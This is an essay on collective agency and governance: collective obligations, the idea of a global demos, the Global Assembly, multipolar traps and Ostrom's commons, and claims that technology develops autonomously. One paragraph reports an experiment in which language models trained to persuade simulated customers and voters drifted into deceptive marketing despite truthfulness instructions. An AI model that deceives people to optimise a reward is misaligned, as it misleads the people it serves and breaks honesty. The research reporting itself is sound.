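Collins thinks obligations are different. Their function is to guide decisions, so a non-agentive group, which can't make decisions, can't have them. Even if every human being decided to halt climate change, she argues, there would be eight billion decisions with the same content, each controlled by the person who made it, and no further decision by humanity. She imagines a giant loudspeaker ordering everyone to halt climate change. Any single listener would feel they were being ordered to do more than they could. Collins concludes that each agent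 has an obligation that derives from the problem, but humanity itself has none.

Virginia Held took a different view in a 1970 article, arguing that a random collective can sometimes be morally responsible. If strangers on a train watch an assault that they could obviously stop together, they may be to blame as a group. If it isn't obvious what they should do, they may be to blame for failing to organize themselves to decide. Bill Wringe argues that some obligations fall on everyone in the world collectively. He distinguishes the group that has an obligation from those the obligation is addressed to, so humanity could have a duty even though only individuals and institutions can receive instructions.

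Collins's loudspeaker is a good objection to Wringe if an obligation has to guide whoever bears it, but Wringe disputes that it does. The objection has less force against a duty to organize. One person can't carry out the instruction "halt climate change", but can act on "help to set up an institution that could halt it", and a head of government can do a lot toward that. However, strangers on a train can organize in seconds, while eight billion people would need decades and the help of many existing institutions, so most of the blame for failing would fall on the people who run those institutions.

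### Does control require agency?

Abilities in Collins's sense fall well short of control. She allows that a group may be able to produce an outcome even if it can do so only while its members aren't trying to produce it together. Milk buyers who reliably even out the price have no way to decide that it should settle at a different level. Control, as Chin and colleagues define it, includes setting a goal and revising it when needed, which a crowd with no way of making decisions can't do.

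But control does not always require a group agent. The people on the beach had a goal, could see where the child was, and could have lengthened the chain if it had fallen short. They controlled the outcome for a few minutes, although Pettit denies that they were a group agent. Governments with a shared plan could do the same for a single chemical over several decades. Issue-level control therefore requires agents who share a goal and track the results, but those agents can be states. Whether their control can be attributed to humanity depends on how far the governments represent their people.

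General control is more demanding because its goals, such as those for population and consumption, have to be compatible. The discursive dilemma arises again here, because separate agreements can each have majority support but be impossible to carry out together. Somebody has to notice the conflict and have the authority to decide which agreement takes priority. If people around the world gave an institution that authority and followed its decisions, humanity would already be close to being a group agent.

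## Is there a global people that could govern itself?

A group agent of eight billion people could be a tyranny, because on Pettit's account its members need not go along with it voluntarily. For example, a world council of twelve officials could choose their own successors and command the only army. Even if the officials were kind, weighed everyone's interests fairly and kept carbon emissions within a safe limit, humanity would not be ruling itself, because nobody else could overrule or replace them.

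To rule itself, humanity would need a global demos, a worldwide people able to govern itself democratically. In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) separate the question of who belongs to a demos from the question of what those people must be like to make and carry out decisions. Earlier writers had often conflated the two.

### Who would belong to a global demos?

A group can't vote on who is allowed to vote without first knowing who may take part in that vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. States usually avoid it by taking their existing citizens as given, but nobody has drawn up a list of citizens for the world.

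One common answer is that everyone a decision may affect should have a say in it. Edward I of England cited the maxim that what touches all, all should approve when he summoned bishops and abbots to parliament in 1295. A narrower version includes only people who are subject to the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* entry illustrates the difference with a country outside the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its people don't have to obey WTO rules, but the tariffs those rules govern still affect them.

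In *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, the political theorist Terry Macdonald treats the broader principle as a rule for sharing out power within institutions, distinct from an ethical principle about whose interests powerful people should consider. The kind council would satisfy the ethical principle but not the rule about power.

The rival answer is that the people who should govern together are those who share a culture and an identity, usually a nation. The two answers define very different groups for climate change, because emissions affect everyone but few people identify with the whole of humanity. People who favour the first answer therefore hope to widen identities to match the problem. Those who favour the second want to reduce the problem's reach, for instance by limiting economic interdependence, so that each nation's decisions affect mainly its own members.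 Neither strategy always works. The second fails for carbon dioxide, for example, because no government can keep its emissions inside its borders.

List and Koenig-Archibugi think humanity is a reasonable candidate for a demos on global issues, because those issues affect everyone. But the people a decision affects may disagree too deeply to decide anything.

### What would the members have to be like?

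List and Koenig-Archibugi count a suitably bounded collection of people as a demos if it could be organized democratically to function as a state-like group agent. That agent need not exist yet, but nothing about the people themselves can be such that it would prevent the agent from working. "Democratically" here means roughly that members are political equals who can take part effectively, come to understand the issues and control the agenda. The people of a stable democracy easily meet this standard, whereas the people of Yugoslavia did not while the country was breaking up. The population of the European Union is somewhere in between, and List and Koenig-Archibugi argue that it is closer to meeting the standard than it was a century ago.

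They propose two practical tests for a demos. The first is external coherence, meaning an observer can attribute consistent preferences to it by some democratic rule such as majority voting. The second is internal cohesion, meaning its members are not too divided to accept decisions and act on them together.

Their example of incoherence is a world split into three equal groups over climate policy:

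| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | All countries cut emissions | Only rich countries cut | No country cuts |
| Group B | Only rich countries cut | No country cuts | All countries cut emissions |
| Group C | No country cuts | All countries cut emissions | Only rich countries cut |

Groups A and C prefer cuts by all countries to cuts by rich countries only. Groups A and B prefer cuts by rich countries to no cuts at all. Yet groups B and C prefer no cuts to cuts by all countries, so the majority's preferences run in a circle. If people voted on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third would win, so whoever set the order of the votes would control the result.

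If every possible ranking were equally likely, such cycles would become more common as the number of people and options grew. List and Koenig-Archibugi reply that real opinions are not spread so evenly, and that even slight unevenness can make cycles much rarer. Studies have found few cycles in practice, though List and Koenig-Archibugi knew of none that covered preferences across national borders.

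Coherence isn't enough, however. Suppose group B grew to 60 per cent of the world and the others shrank to 20 per cent each. The majority's preferences would now be consistent, because they would simply be group B's, but people would be about as divided as before. To measure cohesion, List and Koenig-Archibugi first suggest an index of how widely people's first choices are scattered:

LT = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²)

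Here *p*₁ is the share of people whose first choice is option 1, and so on. The index is 1 if everyone has the same first choice and 3 for the three equal groups. After group B grows, it would be about 2.3.

They put more weight on whether people understand an issue in the same way, which they call meta-agreement. Two people may disagree about tax but agree that the argument is over how much to redistribute. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority cycles cannot occur if the options can be put in a line so that everyone has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. The winner is then the choice of the person whose favourite is in the middle. In the climate example, the natural line runs from no cuts, through cuts by rich countries, to cuts by everyone. Group C doesn't fit because it ranks the middle option last, and no other order fits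 all three groups.

The proposed score for meta-agreement is the size of the largest subgroup that fits a single line, divided by the size of the whole population. The three equal groups score two thirds, which is the lowest possible score with three options, because at least one option must be the last choice of no more than a third of the people, and everyone else fits a line with that option in the middle. Group B's growth would raise the score to 80 per cent, although the underlying disagreement would hardly have changed. List and Koenig-Archibugi compare their measures to a simple and fallible medical test, and this one would need many more options to reveal much about a population.

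### How governments came to agree on a criminal court

List and Koenig-Archibugi then look at the negotiations that created the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. They use governments' positions as a stand-in for the views of the world's people, because no poll had asked people in enough detail what kind of court they wanted.

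Three camps formed in the 1990s. One wanted a strong, independent court. Another wanted a weak court or none, because it feared that great powers would use a court against weaker states. A third wanted the court to answer to the UN Security Council. The delegates mostly stated only their first choices, but List and Koenig-Archibugi infer the rest of their rankings from their arguments. Based on these inferred rankings, the governments' preferences may have formed a cycle like the one over climate policy, in which each option would have lost a majority vote to another.

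By July 1998 the cycle had disappeared. At a conference in Rome, 120 governments voted for a strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. Supporters of the strong court had held workshops and regional meetings, and had made little use of threats or rewards. Non-governmental organizations had given small delegations legal advice and free translations. List and Koenig-Archibugi conclude that deliberation across borders can make a divided world more coherent.

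The case is encouraging but modest. The conference chair put together the final package, which included concessions to doubtful governments. The strong-court camp grew largely by attracting governments that had not taken a clear position, which is easier than changing opponents' minds. The debate took place among officials and activists. The United States, China and India, where nearly two fifths of humanity live, are still not members of the court.

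### Trust, language and identity

Sceptics doubt that agreement among officials could ever create a global people. The philosopher Will Kymlicka, whom List and Koenig-Archibugi quote, thinks that national units with a shared language provide the best and perhaps the only forum for politics in which ordinary citizens deliberate. He also thinks that facing a common danger is not enough to make people a "community of fate", because they must care about each other's fate and want to share it.

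David Miller, another defender of national democracy, argues that a demos needs enough convergence of interests and beliefs. He reports that democrats who value self-government for its own sake also tend to look for sympathy, trust and stable relationships among the members of a demos. These things matter most to people who lose a vote. A farmer who loses a subsidy has reason to accept the result if she trusts the winners to obey the law, listen to her next time and step down when they lose. She also has to follow the argument and answer it, which is hard if it is in a language she can't read.

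Robert Goodin replies that attachments are morally arbitrary in themselves. He thinks the members of a nation ought to decide things together because their lives are intertwined, and the lives of people in different nations now are too. This is a good argument about who should have a say, but it doesn't address Miller's worry about whether people in different nations could use that say well.

### Four readings of a slogan

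The sceptics' case is often summed up as "no global demos, no global democracy". In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, the political theorist Laura Valentini finds four different arguments in the slogan. She holds that an ideal is worth pursuing if it is desirable, if nobody has shown it to be unattainable, and if there is hope of reaching it without doing too much damage.

One argument against the desirability of global democracy is that no decisions apply to everyone. Valentini replies that border controls restrict everyone's freedom of movement, international property law binds nearly everyone, and climate change and trade affect everyone. Thomas Christiano objects that people have unequal stakes in these matters, so equal votes would be unfair. Valentini would instead give people a say in proportion to their stakes, so that people in the Maldives would count for more on climate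 policy than people in Britain. But someone would have to measure the stakes before anyone could vote, which would raise the boundary problem again.

**Valentini accepts that global democracy is infeasible now.** She imagines a democratic world climate organization voting that polluters must pay, and that the United States must therefore admit millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives as those countries flood. She thinks the United States would almost certainly refuse. Her example also weakens the hope that people who can't agree on everything might still govern a single issue together.

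Valentini answers the objection that global democracy will always be infeasible because people may be unable to feel solidarity with billions of strangers, agree on basic principles or keep up with world politics. She points out that citizens of large democracies already have little solidarity with most of their compatriots and manage with some trust and a few shared principles. Canada and India show that democracy can survive great diversity. Political parties summarize information for voters within countries, and members of the European Parliament have tended to vote by party rather than by nation. But her examples come from places that already had common institutions, so they don't show how trust would begin in a world without them.

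One objection to global democracy is that reaching it would do too much harm. Peoples have often formed by resisting a despot, so the world might need a global despot before it could have a global people. Valentini replies that nuclear danger might instead lead states to form a common government, or that people could gradually democratize the bodies that already regulate trade, finance and the environment.

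Her arguments show that the slogan is no reason to give up on global democracy. But her standard is lenient, because an ideal passes if nobody has proved it impossible. The claim that humanity has already governed itself is much stronger, and her concession about the present matters most in judging it.

### The Global Assembly of 2021

In 2021 a group of civil society organizations tried to bring a sample of humanity together to discuss climate change. According to the Global Assembly's page *The Core Assembly*, the organizers chose members through a two-stage lottery. They first used NASA population density data to draw 100 points on the globe, which gave crowded places a better chance of selection. Community organizations near each point then looked for candidates, and the final 100 members roughly matched the world's population in geography, age, gender, income, education and attitudes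 to climate change.

That is about one member for every 80 million people. In a purely random draw, a population of 80 million would have a better than one in three chance of getting no member. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) also reports that recruiters found it hard to choose at random in communities where everybody knows everybody, or to approach strangers on the street where crime was high.

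The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, hearing experts and talking in small groups with translators. They wrote a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth. According to Bürgerrat's *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021), the declaration called on governments and people everywhere to cut emissions drastically and limit warming to 1.5°C. Members read it out on 1 November at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

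In the foreword to the evaluation by Curato and colleagues, the political theorist John Dryzek calls the assembly a landmark that shows ordinary citizens of the world can hold a productive dialogue. The evaluators are more guarded, reporting that many members treated the sessions as a class, with the facilitators as teachers, and had little chance to question the experts because their testimony was recorded. English was the common working language and the quality of translation varied, which gives some support to Kymlicka's point about language. The members came from very different backgrounds, but few of them challenged economic growth or doubted climate change. The evaluators' research centre was a founding partner of the assembly and Curato had chaired one of its advisory committees, which makes their criticisms more believable.

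The assembly seems to have had little effect on governments. Elstub, Sanchez and Sari note in *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* that initial verdicts found limited impact. No government had promised to act on the declaration, and almost no one had authorized the members to speak for humanity. The assembly is better evidence that strangers from across the world can talk to one another than that they can govern. In its *Press area*, the Global Assembly now advertises a successor, a Global Citizens' Assembly for COP30, the 2025 climate conference, "and beyond". A second assembly would come closer to self-rule if governments agreed in advance to adopt its proposals or put them to a vote.

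### Many publics instead of one

Macdonald argues in *Democratizing Global ‘Bodies Politic’* that a demos needs public power, meaning institutions able to carry out its decisions. She thinks it is a mistake to look for a single global people first and give it power afterwards, because no worldwide public could design these institutions from scratch. It would have to understand the causes of very complex problems and know in advance which organizations would solve them. She suggests that people instead take control of institutions that already exist. Her model, taken from the philosopher John Dewey, is the royal courts of twelfth-century England. Kings extended their courts to gain money and prestige, and the courts later became a public service.

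Today's equivalents would include multinational companies, international organizations and large charities. Each would answer to the people it affects. A garment worker in Dhaka might belong to a public that oversees clothing supply chains, another that oversees climate policy, and the citizenry of her own country. None of these publics would have to be her main source of identity, which greatly weakens Kymlicka's objection.

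Macdonald admits that elections would often be unworkable with so many shifting and overlapping constituencies. Responsibilities would overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, so people might not know whom to hold to account. The publics would also have no supreme authority to settle conflicts between them, and general control would require one.

Governments can still exercise issue-level control without a global demos. But only about half of the world's states are democracies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, so the result is only partly humanity's own doing. General control by humanity would need a demos, because people everywhere would have to accept decisions about the world's priorities as their own. There has never been a global people able to do this. Before 1492, most inhabitants of Europe and the Americas did not know that the others existed. List,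 Koenig-Archibugi and Valentini give good reasons to think that such a people could form, but not to expect that it will.

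## How does competition produce outcomes that nobody chose?

When governments decide separately, they can produce a result they all dislike. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept quiet than if both informed. A version with many players is closer to the situation of the world's states.

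### Ten states and a shared sea

Suppose ten states dump waste in a shared sea, and each can stop. A state that stops loses 3 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. If *k* of the other nine stop, a state that joins them gets *k* + 1 − 3 = *k* − 2, and a state that keeps dumping gets *k*.

| Other states that stop | Payoff for stopping | Payoff for dumping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
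| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

In every row, dumping gives a government 2 more than restraint does. If each government looks only at its own payoff, all ten dump and get 0, although they would get 7 each if they all held back. They may all understand this and prefer the clean sea. One government's restraint produces 10 in benefits for the group and takes 3 from that government, which receives only 1 of the 10.

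A penalty can make states choose to stop dumping. If every state that dumps is certain to lose more than 2, each state is better off stopping however many others stop, so all ten reach 7 and none is penalized. But if inspectors catch only one dumper in four, the penalty has to exceed 8, which is more than a state gains from the whole arrangement.

Somebody also has to impose the punishment. Suppose that cutting off trade with one dumper costs 3 and brings that state back into line, which gives every state a benefit of 1. A government that punishes alone pays 3 to gain 1, the same bad bargain it faced over the waste. If the nine other states shared the cost, each would pay a third and come out ahead, but each would gain more by letting the other eight pay. Game theorists call this a second-order free-rider problem. Punishing the states that fail to punish raises the same problem, because each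 state would again prefer that others bear the cost.

But the states don't all have to cooperate. Four that could bind one another would get 4 − 3 = 1 each, which is better than 0, even though the other six would get 4 without restraining themselves. A state big enough to gain more than 3 from its own restraint would stop dumping without any agreement.

### Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander popularized this kind of reasoning in a blog essay, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is the god of child sacrifice who stands for an inhuman civilization in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Alexander uses the name for whatever keeps people in arrangements they all hate. He doesn't think anyone is behind it, and says that picturing the system as an agent shows how little it resembles one.

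Most of his examples are multipolar traps, in which competition pushes every party into conduct that leaves them all worse off. One is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay on the blog Nintil, sets out the figures. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone runs one, each farm earns $700, but an owner who then disconnects his filter earns $999 and leaves the rest with $699. The owners sign a pact to use filters, but one stops complying and others follow.

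Alexander finds the same pattern in countries that buy missiles because their neighbours might, and in parents who take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools. Somebody gains an advantage by giving up something valuable. Rivals copy the move or fall behind, and once they have all copied it, nobody has an advantage and the valuable thing is gone. His most ambitious claim is that sufficiently intense competition continues this way until people have given up every value they can trade for competitiveness.

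He names four things that have held the process back:

- Spare resources let people spend time on art and friendship without losing out to rivals who don't.
- Physical limits make some kinds of ruthlessness useless, since even a slave owner who cares only about profit has to let his slaves eat and sleep.
- Firms have to please customers and attract workers, and politicians have to please voters, so competition often serves what people want.
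- People coordinate, through governments, religions, guilds and social codes that combine agreements with some way of enforcing them.

Alexander expects technology to wear down the first three. A plantation owner with coffee-picking robots, for example, no longer needs to offer wages that people will accept. Coordination might improve, but he thinks it works only while those who coordinate hold most of the force. He hopes for a superintelligent "Gardener" that shares human values and suppresses all its rivals, which would be a form of Bostrom's singleton.

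In *Perfect Competition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that perfect competition would destroy all other value, but points out that value remains, so competition must be imperfect. *Moloch and multi-level selection*, which summarizes his replies to Alexander, adds that the world is too uncertain and changeable for any strategy to stay the best one. These are good reasons to doubt that the destruction of value has gone far, but Alexander doesn't claim that it has. His four brakes explain why value remains, and he worries that they may not last.

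Nintil raises a different difficulty with the example of sweatshops. If factory owners don't much care how their workers live, low wages reflect the owners' preferences, and competition isn't keeping them from an outcome they would all prefer. Something similar could be true of other supposed traps, such as an arms race that ministers deplore in public but that may suit the generals and the manufacturers.

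Unchosen outcomes can also be good. Nintil notes that rapid innovation after the Industrial Revolution let rich countries escape the Malthusian trap, in which population growth cancels out every gain in output, and that few people had set out to achieve this. The escape is a serious objection to Alexander's pessimism, but it isn't evidence that humanity was in control.

### Choosing otherwise and dying out

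A fish farmer who keeps his filter running after everyone else has stopped loses $299 a month, while each of his neighbours earns $1. He can carry on if he has savings. In Alexander's harsher fable about rats on an island, some rats give up art to spend more time looking for food. Once the island is full, the rats that still make art leave fewer descendants and eventually die out. Through this process, called selection, some practices spread because they survive and reproduce better, whether or not anyone prefers them.

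Persuasion has very different effects in the two cases. If all 1,000 farmers became willing to pay for a filter, the lake would be clean within months. But if 99 per cent of the rats resolved to limit their families and the remaining 1 per cent had lineages that grew 10 per cent faster each generation, the fast breeders would be a majority after about 48 generations, even though no rat had changed its mind.

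Selection is less reliable among people because they can switch groups. Alexander discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members have as many children as possible. By the movement's own calculation, a group that began as 2 per cent of the population and averaged eight children per couple, while everyone else had two, would be half the population within three generations. But Alexander also cites an estimate that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, an average of only 1.6 of a couple's eight children would stay in the movement, too few to replace the parents.

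Software doesn't have this protection. In a 2025 experiment discussed in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Nobody asked for deception, but the training reinforced whatever sold, including false claims. The audiences were simulated, so the size of the effect in a real market is uncertain.

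Many real contests combine the two processes. A clothing manufacturer who pays more than his rivals can accept a lower profit for a while, but if the losses continue he goes bankrupt and the cheaper firms take his customers. A competitor's freedom depends on how quickly failure follows. States now have a good deal of freedom, because few have disappeared through conquest since 1945. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and still exists, helped by a treaty under which states in the Americas promise to defend one another. A tribe that gave up its weapons next to the farming states Murphy describes would have been much less likely to survive.

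### Playing the same game again

Nintil doubts that people are as selfish as these models assume, and proposes treating them as 95 per cent selfish. In the fish-farm example, a farmer who valued a dollar of a neighbour's income at five cents would still count his filter as worth only 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about $51 a month, against a cost of $300. He would have to value each neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents for the filter to be worth its cost.

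Nintil's stronger argument is that most dilemmas in real life repeat, so people who cheat today have to deal with the consequences tomorrow. Suppose the ten states face the same choice every year and value next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's. They agree to stop dumping, but if anyone cheats, they will all dump for ever. A state that keeps its word gets 7 every year, worth 7/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 9 once and then nothing. Keeping the agreement pays if

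7/(1 − δ) ≥ 9, or δ ≥ 2/9.

So even a government impatient enough to value next year at a quarter of this year would keep its word. Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If the others take ten years to notice the cheating, the cheat collects 9 in each of those years, and cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.86.

The threat may also be hard to believe. After one state cheats, the nine others still get 6 each if they keep cooperating, but would get 0 if they carried out the threat. This problem is less serious with two players, because copying an opponent's move hurts only that opponent. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments of the repeated two-player game, and they were won by "tit for tat", a program that cooperated first and then copied the opponent's last move. With ten states, one that resumes dumping to punish a cheat also hurts the eight that kept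 their word. Governments therefore need a penalty that targets the cheat, such as a trade ban, and somebody has to bear its cost.

Nintil goes too far in suggesting that cooperation is the equilibrium for smart players of a repeated game. Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, because ten states that all expect the others to keep dumping forever have no reason to stop. Cooperation also fails when a player expects to win outright. For example, a government that thought a new weapon would give it permanent dominance wouldn't fear retaliation next year.

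### When people need only assurance

In some problems nobody wants to cheat as long as everyone else cooperates. The standard example is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep their places, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Hunters prefer the stag if they trust the others, and otherwise go after a hare.

The ten states would be in this position if they were trying to eradicate an infectious disease and one country's failure would let it return everywhere. If every state joins and contributes 3, each gains a net 7. If even one doesn't, those that joined lose 3 and the others get 0. No state gains by being the only one to hold out. But joining is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that all the others will join exceeds 30 per cent, since the expected payoff is 7*p* − 3(1 − *p*). If the other nine decide independently,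 each has to be about 87 per cent likely to join. With 190 states and the same payoffs, the figure rises above 99 per cent.

Alexander's opening example is also an assurance game, although he presents it as the purest kind of trap. In an imaginary country, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who disobeys, objects or fails to enforce the rules. All the citizens hate the system. If they all stopped at once, no one would have a reason to start again, whereas a fish farmer would be tempted to disconnect his filter every month. Nintil argues that such a system would unravel as people admitted their doubts to relatives, who wouldn't kill them, and then to friends. This is plausible where families can talk in private, but people might go on obeying for decades if their rulers paid informers.

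Solving an assurance problem requires credible information, such as public pledges and inspections, but may not require punishment. A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance problem will settle for promises, which its partners will break. A government that makes the opposite mistake will refuse to cooperate without a global enforcer, even though a visible first step would have been enough.

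### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) asks the reader to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds a cow gets the whole profit but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so he adds another, and so does every other herder. The pasture may survive for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep the herds small, but it is ruined once society is stable. Hardin begins by citing two scientists who warned that the nuclear arms race had no technical solution, and he thought the same of population growth. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

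Population growth, the main subject of Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), has not gone as he feared. Women had about five children each on average when he wrote and have 2.3 now, and most countries had no law limiting family size. Parents pay for much of what a child needs, so having a child was never much like adding a cow to a shared pasture, where most of the grass it eats is lost to other herders.

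Unlike Hardin's pasture, many real ones have rules about who may use them and how much they may take. *Tragedy of the commons*, a reference article, notes that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for showing that communities can manage shared resources without rules imposed from above. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) collects studies of pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, including cases where shared management failed.

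One of her cases is Törbel, a Swiss village whose residents share a high summer pasture. A rule dating from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they can feed through the winter. Hay is limited, so the rule caps the herds, and neighbours can easily see who is breaking it. A local official fines offenders and keeps half of each fine, which solves the second-order problem by giving the official a financial reason to punish.

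Another case is Alanya, on the Turkish coast, where about a hundred fishers were fighting over the best places to set their nets in the early 1970s. Over more than a decade of trial and error, members of the local cooperative worked out a rota. Every September the fishers draw lots for named sites, and each day everyone moves one site along, so they all get a turn at the good ones. A fisher with a turn at a good site arrives early and finds any intruder there, so monitoring takes almost no extra effort. Ostrom nevertheless judged the arrangement fragile. Elsewhere in Turkey, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, fishers failed to limit their competition.

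These cases refute the claim that users of a commons must ruin it unless an outsider takes over. They don't show how often communities succeed, because Ostrom worked from cases that researchers happened to have studied.

### From villages to states

Ostrom found eight "design principles" that long-lasting arrangements tended to share and failed ones tended to lack. States can meet only some of them.

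| Design principle | How far states can meet it |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Workable for a river basin, but nobody can fence off the atmosphere |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs in proportion to benefits | Countries differ so much in wealth that they dispute what is proportionate |
| A say for users in changing the rules | Governments have one, but many of their citizens don't |
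| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Satellites can watch forests and missile silos, but not the inside of a laboratory |
| Penalties that start small and grow | States can use tariffs and sanctions, though punishing a great power is costly |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | International courts usually need both sides' consent |
| Higher authorities that respect the users' right to organize | No authority above the states interferes with them, and none helps them |
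| For large resources, small bodies nested in larger ones | Towns, provinces and states are nested, but no world authority sits above them |

The right to organize matters a good deal, because Ostrom's communities lived under governments. The fishers of Alanya enforced the rota themselves, but they deposited their list of sites with the mayor and the local police, and national law gave their cooperative some standing. Villagers in Törbel could argue over cows without fearing that a rival faction would use armed force. States have no higher authority to protect them in this way when they make agreements with each other.

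States do have some advantages over villagers. There are fewer than 200 of them, they expect to deal with one another indefinitely, and they can afford good monitoring. A handful also account for most of the world's emissions and weapons, so a small group could achieve a great deal.

In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues considered whether the local lessons would apply to global problems. They worried that a treaty binds only the governments that consent to it, which lets any of them hold out for better terms. They also worried that people have only one planet to experiment with. If one village ruins its pasture, people in the next valley can learn from the mistake, but a failed experiment with the climate would affect everyone.

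States without a common ruler can enforce some restraint on one another, but probably least where restraint is most expensive. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a "climate club", whose members would price carbon emissions and put a tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. The tariff would bring the members revenue, much as the fines do for the official in Törbel, so they would have less reason to leave the punishing to others. In his model, the club works well with a modest carbon price and much less well with a high one, because staying outside then saves a country more than the tariff costs it.

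### Traps as failures of control

The states around the polluted sea have a common goal, can see that they are missing it, and know which actions would achieve it. By Chin and colleagues' standard, they fail to control the outcome because the individual states pursue aims that don't serve the common one. The delivery company in the first section had the same problem with its drivers and solved it with pay and rules. Ten governments with the same wants would all stop dumping if they faced a reliable penalty of 2.1, so their failure without the penalty is poor evidence that they could never succeed.

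It is still a failure, and a sceptic can fairly reply that a penalty nobody can impose does no good. The historical version of the sceptics' argument is therefore a matter of degree. Traps are easiest to escape when there are few players, cheating is visible and punishment takes little effort, and hardest when one secret defection could bring lasting dominance. Selection is a more serious threat, because a group that shows restraint may not survive to try again. Unchecked worldwide, selection would lead to what the researcher Guive Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

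Governments and companies often say that competition leaves them no choice. Rivals can test this claim by offering a verifiable agreement to stop together. A government that competes only because its rivals do should be glad to accept. If it refuses terms it could check and enforce, it probably prefers to compete, perhaps because it expects to win.

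## Does technology develop regardless of what people decide?

Companies that say competition leaves them no choice are often talking about a new technology. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul developed this idea into a general theory in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean all methods that people adopt for their efficiency, from assembly lines to propaganda, and argued that technique had become autonomous. He thought that once people can measure which of two methods works better, nobody really chooses between them.

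The political theorist Langdon Winner traced the history of the idea that technology develops regardless of what people decide in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, a school that buys a machine for marking multiple-choice tests may start teaching whatever fits such a test. Control includes setting goals, so reverse adaptation could weaken people's control even if their machines worked perfectly.

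People who call technology autonomous may be making any of three claims:

- Inventions arrive in a fixed order, whoever makes them.
- Established systems resist redirection.
- Rivals force one another to adopt whatever works.

### Do inventions arrive in a fixed order?

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, October 2025) argues that physical constraints and economic incentives will lead humanity to roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses now. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all human work.

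People who argue that technology develops regardless of what anyone decides draw much of their evidence from simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

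In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. Robert K. Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 such "multiples", of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had four or more. Merton concluded that multiples are the normal case. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would also have been multiples if other scientists hadn't dropped their work when they saw the result in print.

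These lists show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had died as a child, people would still have had telephones by about 1880. But Hall and Héroult had read the same chemistry and hoped to sell to the same kind of customer, so we can learn little from their matching inventions about what would have happened if their societies had wanted something else.

The lists also leave out anything that people could have invented but didn't. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, 368 apples would each have one person reaching for them, 184 would have two, 61 would have three and 368 would have none. The ratio of pairs to triples is about 3 to 1, not far from the 3.5 to 1 in Merton's list. So multiples could be common even if people overlooked more than a third of the discoveries within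 their reach. Somebody would probably pick the remaining apples later, which supports the view that inventions arrive eventually, but not the view that they arrive at a fixed time.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or an electric light before learning to generate electricity. But the telescope doesn't depend on electricity. If each invention depends only on the earlier ones in its own chain, the inventions in two chains of three can arrive in 20 orders, and those in three such chains can arrive in 1,680.

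Their other evidence is that isolated civilizations came to resemble each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Spanish and the Aztecs had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. This is better evidence than the simultaneous inventions because the two peoples had no books or customers in common. But the sample is small. Spain had learned to use zero from the Arab world, which had learned it from India, so the comparison is between only two regions, the Americas and the connected peoples of Europe, Asia and Africa.

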